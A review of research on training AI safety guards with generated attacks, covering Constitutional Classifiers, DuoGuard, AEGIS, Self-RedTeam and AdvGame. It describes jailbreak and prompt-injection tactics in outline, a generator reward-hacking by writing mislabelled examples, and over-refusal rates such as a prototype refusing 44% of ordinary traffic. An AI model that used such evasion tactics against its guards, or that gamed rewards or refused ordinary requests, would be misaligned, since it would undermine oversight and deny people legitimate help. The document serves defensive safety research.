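Developers of guard classifiers, like developers of fake-review detectors, have too few labelled attacks, so they generate their own. In the standard method, a language model writes harmful and harmless requests, another process disguises them by rewording, translation or known jailbreak techniques, and a classifier trains on the labelled results. The generator and the guard are usually separate networks. In a few recent systems, the generator is also rewarded when the guard misclassifies an example, which makes this co-training.

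### How Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a guard that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a domain. These matter most because someone without expertise would need reliable answers at many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be much less useful to them.

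The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that define forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permit explanations of school chemistry. A "helpful-only" model, trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones, writes requests on every topic, then writes both harmful and harmless replies. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers then create more examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.

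They can also use automated red teaming, in which they give the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and ask it for new attacks. The model still only follows instructions and gets no reward when an attack succeeds. Anthropic therefore obtained its attack samples without training an attacker like GPT-Red.

The finished guard has two parts. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the reply while the chatbot is still writing it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the program cuts the reply off. For a reply of T tokens, training minimises

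loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p_t for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so it is large when p_t is far from y. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, helps the network retain its ability to model language. The program can't undo a decision to stop, so p_t gradually changes during training from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far.

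### Results with people and with held-out disguises

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it and offering up to $15,000 per successful report. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

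This test was harder than most because the attackers were motivated people who could invent their own attacks. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impossible to deploy. Some of its resistance to attacks must have come from a very low threshold for refusing.

The second version covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues tested it on automated jailbreak attempts, including 5,681 that used disguises that were not in the training data.

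| | Claude with safety training only | With the classifiers added |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | 95% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The extra refusals amount to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The gap between 14% and 95% measures the value of having a guard, but it is only weak evidence about generated attacks. A more useful comparison is with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers prompted to act as the guard, using plain instructions, step-by-step reasoning or 32 examples from the training set. The small trained classifiers blocked more attacks than Sonnet did with any of these methods, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run. Shifting a threshold can't reduce both missed attacks and wrongful refusals, and Sonnet was the more capable model overall,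 so training on the generated examples probably explains the classifiers' better results.

Surprisingly, the output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that the disguises were new only to the input classifier, because the output classifier never sees the prompt. The new disguises also tended to make Claude's replies worse and stranger, which probably made the replies easier to spot.

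### What the generated attacks contributed

Several experiments in the paper vary part of the training recipe, but none removes all the generated attacks. Doing so would leave the classifiers with hardly any harmful examples to learn from.

In one experiment, the researchers varied the number of kinds of disguise while keeping the amount of training text at a quarter of the full set. They then measured the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate. Training on more kinds of disguise generally led to more attacks being caught. This fits the results for fake images, where a detector trained on more varied fakes also did better on images from new generators.

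The evidence on automated red teaming is mixed. Adding its attacks improved the prototype's classifiers, but the second version left them out because preliminary experiments showed that the "benign" examples from the same process were too close to the forbidden topics and made the labels noisy. Automated red teaming therefore did not contribute to the 95% figure, although known jailbreak techniques were among the disguises. Sharma and colleagues also warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and advise checking that each generated jailbreak works on an unrestricted model.

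Another experiment comes closer to the question of shared weights. The researchers trained the same classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeping the data and settings fixed. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, was the best starting point. The version with ordinary safety training and the helpful-only version, the kind of model that writes the attacks, were both worse. The researchers attribute this to both kinds of extra training, which they say leave a model with an existing notion of harm that conflicts with the constitution. This is not a direct test of attack training, because learning to comply with harmful requests isn't the same as learning to write jailbreaks, but it is some evidence against expecting the attack-writing model to make the better guard.

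### The 2026 system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first looked for weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material, or get the chatbot to phrase its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Such tricks also make the chatbot less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this general kind and to 49% under another. The gap worried the researchers because it implies that a clever attacker could find a trick that reduces accuracy less.

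Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. They used their standard input classifier for this without special training, so any improvement came from showing it more of the conversation rather than from a new kind of attack data.

The exchange classifier was expensive, so they put a cheaper check in front of it and passed on only the suspicious conversations. In the final system the cheap check is a linear probe, a single layer that reads the internal activity of the Claude model under guard. At each token it computes

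z_t = w · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is the model's activity at that token, gathered from all its layers, and w and b are learned weights. Training averages this score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. It also weights each position's error in proportion to exp(z_t), with z_t now standing for the averaged score. Many harmful conversations open innocently, and an unweighted loss would push the probe towards "50% harmful" on any opening that both kinds share. With the weighting, positions that the probe considers harmless count for little, while a confident false alarm costs a lot.

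The table compares four versions of the guard. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
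| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and clear. The final system refuses 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of producing one or none. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

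The probe is also relevant to whether a text generator's own weights help with detection. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts were not in the training data. They set every detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The probe beat a small separate classifier and nearly matched one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, while adding almost no computation. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe made different mistakes.

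So a separate classifier misses some of the information about attacks contained in a model's internal activity while it writes. But Claude had not been trained as an attacker, so the result does not show whether attack training would add anything.

### Rewarding a generator for the guard's mistakes

In Anthropic's method, the generator gets no feedback on whether its attacks got past the guard. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds this feedback. Its guard, DuoGuard, is a small classifier with 0.5 billion parameters that covers English, French, German and Spanish.

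They started with about two million labelled examples from public collections. The generator, an uncensored model with 8 billion parameters, takes an example and writes eight new ones in a chosen language, keeping the original label. It rewrites harmless examples as well as harmful ones. The guard then classifies the results, and those it gets wrong go into its training data. In the researchers' theory, the generator's reward for each example is

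reward = −log p(correct label)

where p is the probability that the guard gives to the right answer. If the guard is 90% sure of the right label, the reward is 0.11. If it gives the right label only 10%, the reward is 2.30. In practice, the generator trains on pairs of its own examples, learning to prefer the one that fooled the guard.

Deng and colleagues describe this as a minimax game, as in a GAN:

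min over guards, max over generators: E[−log p(correct label)] − β × KL

KL measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. They prove that the two models converge to an equilibrium, in which neither can improve by changing alone, if β is large enough. This condition requires β to be above 8, but their experiments used 0.01. The proof therefore doesn't cover the training that produced DuoGuard, so the case for the method rests on the experimental results.

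The table gives F1 scores in English for DuoGuard and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard classifier.

| Test | DuoGuard | Llama Guard 3 | Same collection in DuoGuard's starting data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | Yes |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | No |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | No |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | No |
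| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | No |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 | |

DuoGuard is one-sixteenth the size of its rival and scores higher on average, but two of its four wins are on datasets whose training portions it was trained on. On the other four datasets, each model wins two, and RTP-LX accounts for most of the average lead.

The comparison with Llama Guard can't isolate the generator's contribution, because the two guards learned from different data. As a control, Deng and colleagues trained the same classifier on the starting data alone. Adding generated examples improved its scores in French and especially in German and Spanish. However, the starting data were 81% English, and the first batch of generated examples was only 13% English, so the gains may have come from the extra German and Spanish text, which machine translation would also have supplied. To show that the reward helped, the researchers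 would have needed to train a third classifier on examples from a generator that never received a reward.

Any benefit seems to come from the data. The guard starts from scratch in each round, so competition can affect it only by changing which examples it trains on. The final dataset also worked about as well for two other base models, which scored 75.7 and 76.2 on the English tests.

### When the reward didn't help

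*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, by Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025), provides something close to the missing comparison. They trained a 300-million-parameter guard and used a 7-billion-parameter generator to write extra training examples for it. In the plain version, the generator learned to imitate training examples that were difficult for a small classifier. In the adversarial version, reinforcement learning rewarded the generator according to the classifier's error on the examples it wrote. Each version of the generator then wrote 10,000 examples to train the guard further.

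| Source of extra examples | F1 on ToxicChat | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Generator that imitates difficult examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Generator rewarded for the guard's errors | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| The same after a second round | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The last column, unlike F1, doesn't depend on the guard's threshold. On this measure, the plain generator's examples made the guard better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, but F1 fell, presumably because the extra training had moved the threshold to a worse point. The reward improved neither measure, and after a second round the guard was worse than with no generated examples. Ilin and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across repeated runs, so the first round is best read as a tie.

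The researchers found that the rewarded generator had exploited the reward by writing harmful prompts when asked for safe ones and safe prompts when asked for harmful ones. These prompts carried the wrong labels, so a guard that classified them correctly was counted as failing. To filter out such examples, Deng and colleagues had an untrained copy of their generator rate each new example from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and they discarded any whose rating didn't match its label. The Apple result is therefore evidence against rewarding guard errors without checking labels, but a better-designed reward might still work.

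The plain generator's examples also raised the area under the curve from 0.704 to 0.751 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which was not in the training mix. Gains on HarmBench, another held-out test, are weaker evidence because it contains only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1.

Resemblance to real data made a larger difference than the reward did. In a separate experiment, a guard trained on a million generated examples based on ToxicChat reached an area of 0.56. Keeping only the examples that most resembled real ones, judged by a language model's internal representation of each text, raised the area to 0.79. F1 also rose from 0.55 to 0.77, so the improvement was not just a threshold shift. Zaheer and colleagues found something similar in surveillance video, where artificial anomalies helped only if they looked like what the detector would encounter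 in use.

### Evolving the instructions instead of the weights

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, co-trained an attacker and a detector without changing the weights of either. They worked on a problem at National Taiwan University, where a language model graded essays and some students hid instructions in theirs to get better marks. The attacker is a piece of text to insert in an essay, and the detector is an instruction for a language model on how to recognise such text.

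The program alternates between improving the attack and improving the detector's instruction. A language model identifies where the current attack failed, describes how to improve it, and writes new versions. The program keeps the versions that best evade the detector and raise the grade. The detector's instruction then goes through the same process against the best attack. The program scores each instruction on both the attacks it catches and the honest essays it passes, so an instruction that flags everything doesn't score well.

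Training used 50 harmless essays written by GPT. The test used 143 real student essays with injections and 100 without, so both the attacks and the harmless text came from a new source. The d' values are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Injections caught | Honest essays flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, first instruction | 8% | 1% | 0.9 |
| AEGIS after two cycles | 75% | 12% | 1.8 |
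| AEGIS after eight cycles | 84% | 12% | 2.2 |
| Instruction written by people | 64% | 9% | 1.7 |
| Llama Guard | 61% | 19% | 1.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 54% | 27% | 0.7 |

Some of the improvement is a threshold shift, since the later instructions tell the model to report an injection whenever it is in doubt. But d' more than doubled, so the detector also became better at telling the two kinds of essay apart. It outperformed the human-written instruction, but the test favoured the detector because all 143 injections had already got past a defence used in the course, and the human-written instruction is adapted from that defence.

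As a control, Liu and colleagues evolved the detector against a fixed set of attacks. It overfitted to them and caught fewer of the students' injections, while the false alarm rate hardly differed. They report this only in a graph, without exact figures. Still, it is one of the few comparisons of adapting and fixed attackers that tests real attacks and measures false alarms, and it agrees with the GREATER result for machine-written text.

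Co-training here produced a one-paragraph instruction, and how much it helps depends on the model using it. With the instruction from the eighth cycle, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 98% of the injections, up from 62% with the first instruction, while GPT-4.1 nano caught 15%. AEGIS shows that competing with an attacker can uncover better instructions for a capable model, but no model practised anything, so it doesn't test whether attack practice changes what a model can detect.

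### Innocent text that looks like an attack

The main objection to guards trained on generated data is that they learn the generator's writing style, or which words tend to appear in dangerous prompts, and then flag innocent people. Fomin's classifiers and the jailbreak detector trained on Qwen's output both did worse on unfamiliar sources, which is some evidence for this objection.

General-purpose detectors can perform poorly in a new domain. Llama Guard flagged 19 of the 100 honest Taiwanese essays. The perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, flagged 27, so a teacher who acted on either detector would accuse many honest students. The perplexity filter also missed nearly half of the injections.

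Average false-positive rates can also hide much higher rates on particular topics. Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, they added 3.4 points to the 3.6% that Claude already refused, about nine times the increase on ordinary traffic. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test for graduate students. People with a serious interest in chemistry are the most likely to have harmless requests flagged. The 2026 probe had a similar weakness, flagging more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

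Human experts wrote the GPQA questions, so the generator's style doesn't explain that result well. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to the classifiers' limited ability, since telling an advanced but harmless question from a dangerous one takes real knowledge of chemistry. In their tests, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness.

The usual answer to the objection is to train on harmless look-alikes, innocent text that shares the topic, vocabulary or disguise of an attack. Anthropic's constitution lists permitted topics for this reason. Sharma and colleagues compared training with and without the examples generated from that list, keeping a large pool of ordinary harmless text in both cases. Including the look-alikes improved robustness by more than 40%. Harmless examples help catch attacks because the researchers set the threshold to keep false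 alarms below a fixed limit. A classifier that scores innocent chemistry text as suspicious needs a very high threshold to stay within that limit, and then misses real attacks.

They also removed harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects and harmful text on other subjects from the list, one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. In preliminary work, they reduced false alarms by finding topics that the classifier wrongly refused, adding these to the permitted list and training again.

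Look-alikes also address the problem of style if the same model writes both classes and both get the same disguises. Having generated reviews under both labels probably helped Liu and Poesio's detector in the same way. The essay detectors were not prepared for student writing in this way.

The method has limits. Look-alikes that resemble real attacks too closely make the labels ambiguous, which is why Anthropic dropped its automated red-teaming data from the second version. DuoGuard scored lower than Llama Guard on XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether guards refuse innocent requests, even though its starting data included many harmless questions with alarming keywords. Writing good look-alikes requires a clear idea of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and a developer can produce them without training a model to attack.

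## Training one model as both attacker and defender

DuoGuard's generator and guard are separate networks. Some research groups have instead trained a single language model as both attacker and defender, which combines shared weights with co-training. The model learns to defend against attacks rather than to detect them. In Self-RedTeam, the best documented of these systems, a separate classifier does the labelling and stays fixed throughout training.

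Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They first tested it on one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and later on four other models.

### How Self-RedTeam works

Each round starts with a plain request, called a seed, from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts. Half the seeds are harmful, and the other half are innocent requests worded much like harmful ones.

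The model first gets instructions to act as the attacker. It rewrites a harmful seed prompt to disguise the intent, or an innocent one to make it look suspicious. Then, with the same weights but ordinary instructions, it acts as the defender and answers the rewritten prompt. In each role, the model reasons before it responds and can't see its reasoning from the other role. Half the seeds skip the attacker and go to the defender unchanged.

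WildGuard, a separate classifier with 7 billion parameters, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should, each with a size of 1 in the table. The attacker's reward is the exact opposite of the defender's.

| Prompt | Defender's response | Harm part | Refusal part | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
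|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Innocent | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Innocent | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Both roles get a small extra reward for using the right format. The attacker gets another extra reward if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, which stops the attacker from winning by changing the subject. The program then uses the rewards from both roles to update the weights they share.

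The defender gets the highest reward for refusing harmful prompts and answering innocent ones, which gives it some incentive to learn to tell them apart. The attacker has less incentive, because its instructions identify the seed as harmful or innocent. But it practises writing both kinds of prompt, and the reward for matching labels gives it feedback on how WildGuard separates harmful prompts from innocent ones. This makes Self-RedTeam a more favourable test of the everyday claim than *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, where everything the attacker writes is meant as an attack.

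### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues motivate the design with a theorem about Nash equilibria, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose a reward model scores each exchange −1 if the response is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. By the theorem, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe at any equilibrium.

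The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still gets an unsafe response. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would give the defender an average score of −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must work at least as well for the attacker, so the defender's equilibrium score is also −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything. It could therefore do better by changing only its own strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

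The last step assumes that a bare refusal always counts as safe and never scores below 0. This is reasonable, but La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that when a game scores only safety on malicious requests, refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy. A defender can therefore satisfy the theorem and still be useless because it refuses every request. Self-RedTeam's actual rewards discourage this, since refusing an innocent prompt earns 0 instead of 2.

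The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the reward model scores the response as safe. The proof also doesn't rely on shared weights and would apply equally to two separate networks, so it gives no reason to expect that learning to attack makes a model a better defender.

### Results against a defender trained alone

As a control, Liu and colleagues trained the same models only as defenders, on a fixed set of prompts. They also tried giving both versions supervised training on ordinary helpful answers, because the game doesn't reward conversation quality. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they tested, gave harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak.

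| Training | Attack success rate | With added supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | – |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 37.2% |

Self-play cut the attack success rate by 24 percentage points more than training only as a defender did, or by 13 points more with the supervised training. It also did better on WildJailbreak with the other four models.

The gains were less consistent on other tests. When supervised training was included, self-play and defender-only training scored within two points of each other on three of the four smaller models. This held for both DAN, a collection of widely shared jailbreaks, and the disguised prompts in HarmBench. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds for training, so its disguised test prompts, though new to the models, came from a familiar source. This can make a system look more general than it is, as Fomin found with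 classifiers.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with two defences that don't use a language model to write attacks. One of these, LLM-LAT, trains a model to behave safely while its internal activity is being disturbed. On Llama 3.1, it allowed fewer successful attacks from WildJailbreak than self-play with supervised training (13.8% against 19.2%), but the model answered only 0.4% of the innocent questions in XSTest, compared with 94.8% for the self-play model. The other defence, CircuitBreaker, answered 93.6% and did much better than self-play on DAN, but worse on WildJailbreak. It had almost no effect on a Qwen model. Self-play therefore balanced robustness and helpfulness reasonably well, though models can also be made more robust without attack training.

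### More refusals or better discrimination

WildJailbreak includes innocent prompts that look like attacks, so its results can show whether self-play only made the models more likely to refuse. In the table, a hit is avoiding a harmful answer, and a false alarm is refusing an innocent prompt. The d' values are calculated from the published rates for the four smaller models. Each cell shows the result for defender-only training, then the result for self-play.

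| Model | Supervised training added | Attack success rate | Innocent prompts refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 68.1% → 51.0% | 3.5% → 5.2% | 1.3 → 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 65.5% → 53.9% | 1.5% → 3.4% | 1.8 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 59.4% → 31.8% | 1.5% → 6.0% | 1.9 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 56.6% → 48.9% | 0.8% → 2.1% | 2.2 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 34.5% → 14.0% | 4.8% → 14.8% | 2.1 → 2.1 |
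| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 25.9% → 21.4% | 5.9% → 6.4% | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | No | 69.5% → 53.6% | 5.6% → 8.2% | 1.1 → 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | Yes | 43.2% → 24.0% | 10.6% → 19.4% | 1.4 → 1.6 |

Self-play made the model refuse more innocent prompts in every row. The d' values rose by at most 0.3 and fell slightly in two rows. Most of the extra robustness therefore looks like a shift in the refusal threshold, which a developer might have achieved by making the defender-only model refuse more readily.

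These d' values are rough. A harmless answer that isn't a refusal counts as a hit, even though the model may have misunderstood the request. When a model refuses only 1% or 2% of innocent prompts, a few different answers would noticeably change d'. Still, if self-play had greatly improved the models' ability to recognise attacks, the gains should have been larger and more consistent.

Liu and colleagues argue that their gains don't come from trivial refusals. They point out that the last model in the table answered 80.6% of innocent prompts after self-play with private reasoning and supervised training, but only 47.0% after self-play alone. This shows that a version of self-play can avoid extreme caution. A better comparison is the defender-only model with the same supervised training, which answered 89.4%.

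### Fresh attacks and shared weights arrive together

Even the part of the gain that doesn't come from a threshold shift has several possible causes, because self-play changed three things at once. It gave the defender new attacks throughout training, trained the defender's own weights to attack, and used 50% more training samples.

A more basic problem is that the defender-only control, as described, trained on plain requests but was tested on disguised ones. The seeds came from the plain parts of WildJailbreak, and only the attacker, which this control lacked, disguised them. Any reasonable supply of disguised prompts might have closed much of the gap, including one written in advance by a separate model.

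Isolating the effect of shared weights would require a version of self-play where the attacker has its own weights, but Liu and colleagues published no such comparison for any of the five models. Another good test would be to measure how safely a model answers after being trained only as an attacker. If it resisted attacks better than the model it started from, that would be direct evidence that learning to attack helps with defence. Liu and colleagues did train such a model, but they studied only its attacks and did not include it in their safety results.

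What they learned from this attacker-only model does support co-training. Facing a defender that never changed, it settled on one trick, which accounted for 86% of a sample of its attacks. The most common strategy in self-play accounted for only 30%. To summarise the difference, the researchers used the entropy H of each distribution, which is higher when attacks are spread more evenly over strategies. The effective number of strategies is

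2^H

This gives 4.6 for self-play (H = 2.20) and 1.9 for the attacker-only model (H = 0.90). Varied examples also made better training data for the image detectors and Anthropic's guard classifiers. But a separate attacker facing a changing defender could produce equally varied examples.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using a single model. It needs less memory than two, and it can find and correct its own blind spots instead of adapting to an outside attacker's typical attacks. Neither reason depends on attack skill carrying over to defence.

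### The case against sharing weights

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker and defender should not share weights, because sharing mixes two conflicting objectives and can make the attacks weaker and less varied. In the worst case, the attacker may learn to refuse, as a good defender would. Their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time.

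Some models in Self-RedTeam do refuse to write attacks when playing the attacker. Liu and colleagues sampled thousands of attacker turns and found that Llama 3.1 refused 25% of the time. The rate was 7% in a version of Llama with its refusals removed, and about 0.1% or less in three Qwen models. They attribute the refusals to Llama's existing caution, which persists in the attacker role. Without refusal rates from before training, it is hard to tell how much self-play contributed. If training did spread caution between the roles, it spread from defence to attack, the opposite of what the everyday claim requires.

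Paulus and colleagues also object that a model is unsafe as a defender if it can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions. The objection is sound if users can put the model in the attacker role. Liu and colleagues consider the risk small because their defenders resist most attacks, and they suggest keeping the attacker's instructions private.

Another objection is that if the two rewards are exact opposites, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects an innocent one. This brings the attacker's task closer to telling harmful requests from innocent ones. However, the two models have separate weights, so anything the attacker learns about this distinction can reach the defender only through the prompts the attacker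 writes.

### How much the two roles conflict

La Malfa and colleagues measured the conflict between the two roles directly. During training, each role has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that role's reward fastest. Training a single model on both roles adds the attacker's gradient, a, to the defender's, d. Cosine similarity measures how far the two agree:

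cos(a, d) = (a · d) / (|a| × |d|)

Here a · d is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |d| are the lengths of the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when both roles push the weights in the same direction and −1 when they push in opposite directions. At 0 the gradients are at right angles, so a small step that helps one role leaves the other's reward unchanged.

For a model with shared weights, the measured cosine was −0.00831, with a sample size of 500. The sign indicates a conflict, but the angle between the gradients is only about half a degree more than a right angle. If both gradients are equally long, a small combined step improves the defender's reward by

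1 + cos(a, d) = 0.992

times as much as the defender's own step would. The attacker's update therefore cancels less than 1% of the defender's progress. Even if the attacker's gradient were ten times as long, it would cancel only about 8%.

A cosine this close to zero is weak evidence that sharing weights does serious damage. It is equally weak evidence for the everyday claim that learning to attack directly teaches a model to defend. If that were true, the cosine between the two gradients should be clearly positive. The near-zero value suggests that each role learns almost independently of the other, at least over a single small step. Effects could still build up over many steps, and an average could hide strong agreement on some prompts and strong conflict on others.

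### Two adapters on one frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy is Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, a design from their earlier work. It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of trainable weights, known as adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. In the largest model they tested, the adapters amount to less than 1% of the full model. Each role's updates change only its own adapter, so the two gradients share no weights and their dot product is exactly zero.

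They also prove that, with the attacker held fixed, a small enough step along the defender's gradient g always helps the defender. For a step of size η, its objective rises by at least

η × (1 − Lη/2) × |g|²

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. This is positive when η is below 2/L. The result concerns one step against one attacker. It doesn't guarantee that training will end with a safe model, because the attacker also changes and the defender must then adapt to different prompts.

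Both roles can still use whatever the frozen model had learned about attacks before this training, but the attacker's training updates do not change the defender's weights. Any improvement in the defender must therefore come from training on the attacks rather than from learning to generate them.

La Malfa and colleagues tested the design on conversations where the attacker splits a harmful request into several turns that each look innocent. They measured how often the original model, acting as attacker, succeeded against the defender before and after training. WildMosaic, their own collection of requests, has a test set of 100 harmful and 100 innocent ones kept out of training.

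| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Innocent prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | WildMosaic | 17.0% → 7.7% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | WildJailbreak | 15.4% → 7.3% | 1.4% → 6.7% |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | WildMosaic | 63.0% → 48.5% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | WildJailbreak | 42.1% → 36.2% | 0.1% → 10.6% |

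Qwen's result on WildMosaic is the most encouraging. Attack success fell by more than half with almost no extra refusals, so this defender got better at separating harmful conversations from innocent ones. The improvement carried over less well to WildJailbreak, the less familiar source. There, Qwen blocked about eight more attacks per hundred but also refused about five more innocent prompts per hundred. Gemma blocked six more attacks per hundred and refused more than ten more innocent prompts per hundred. La Malfa and colleagues caution that a lower attack success rate alone doesn't show that a model is better at telling attacks from innocent prompts.

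They also report large gains on AdvBench, an older collection of 520 harmful requests, but these gains are weak evidence of performance on new requests. The training set included 475 of the 520, as they acknowledge in their appendix, although they describe AdvBench as a test outside the training distribution.

The experiment does not compare the adapters with a version that shares weights. It shows that defence can improve without shared attack training, but not whether sharing would have made the defenders better or worse.

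### Separate models in AdvGame

AdvGame comes closer to a comparison, because Paulus and colleagues also tested the published Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B on the same prompts and with the same judge. GPT-4o, which was not used to train either system, judged whether the answers were harmful.

AdvGame also trains differently from Self-RedTeam. Its judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately. The models generate their training text with a moving average of their recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. The table gives attack success rates for the full system, for versions that each change one feature, and for a version trained by a method closer to Self-RedTeam's.

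| Defender, all based on Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, trained on scores by a method closer to Self-RedTeam's | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame with answers scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
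| AdvGame, full system | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The full AdvGame system beat Self-RedTeam by a wide margin. It complied with fewer of WildJailbreak's innocent prompts (94.4%, against 98.4% for Self-RedTeam), but a greater tendency to refuse doesn't fully explain its advantage. Combining these rates with the attack success rates gives a d', a measure of how well a model separates harmful prompts from innocent ones wherever it sets its refusal threshold, of about 3.0 for AdvGame and 2.4 for Self-RedTeam.

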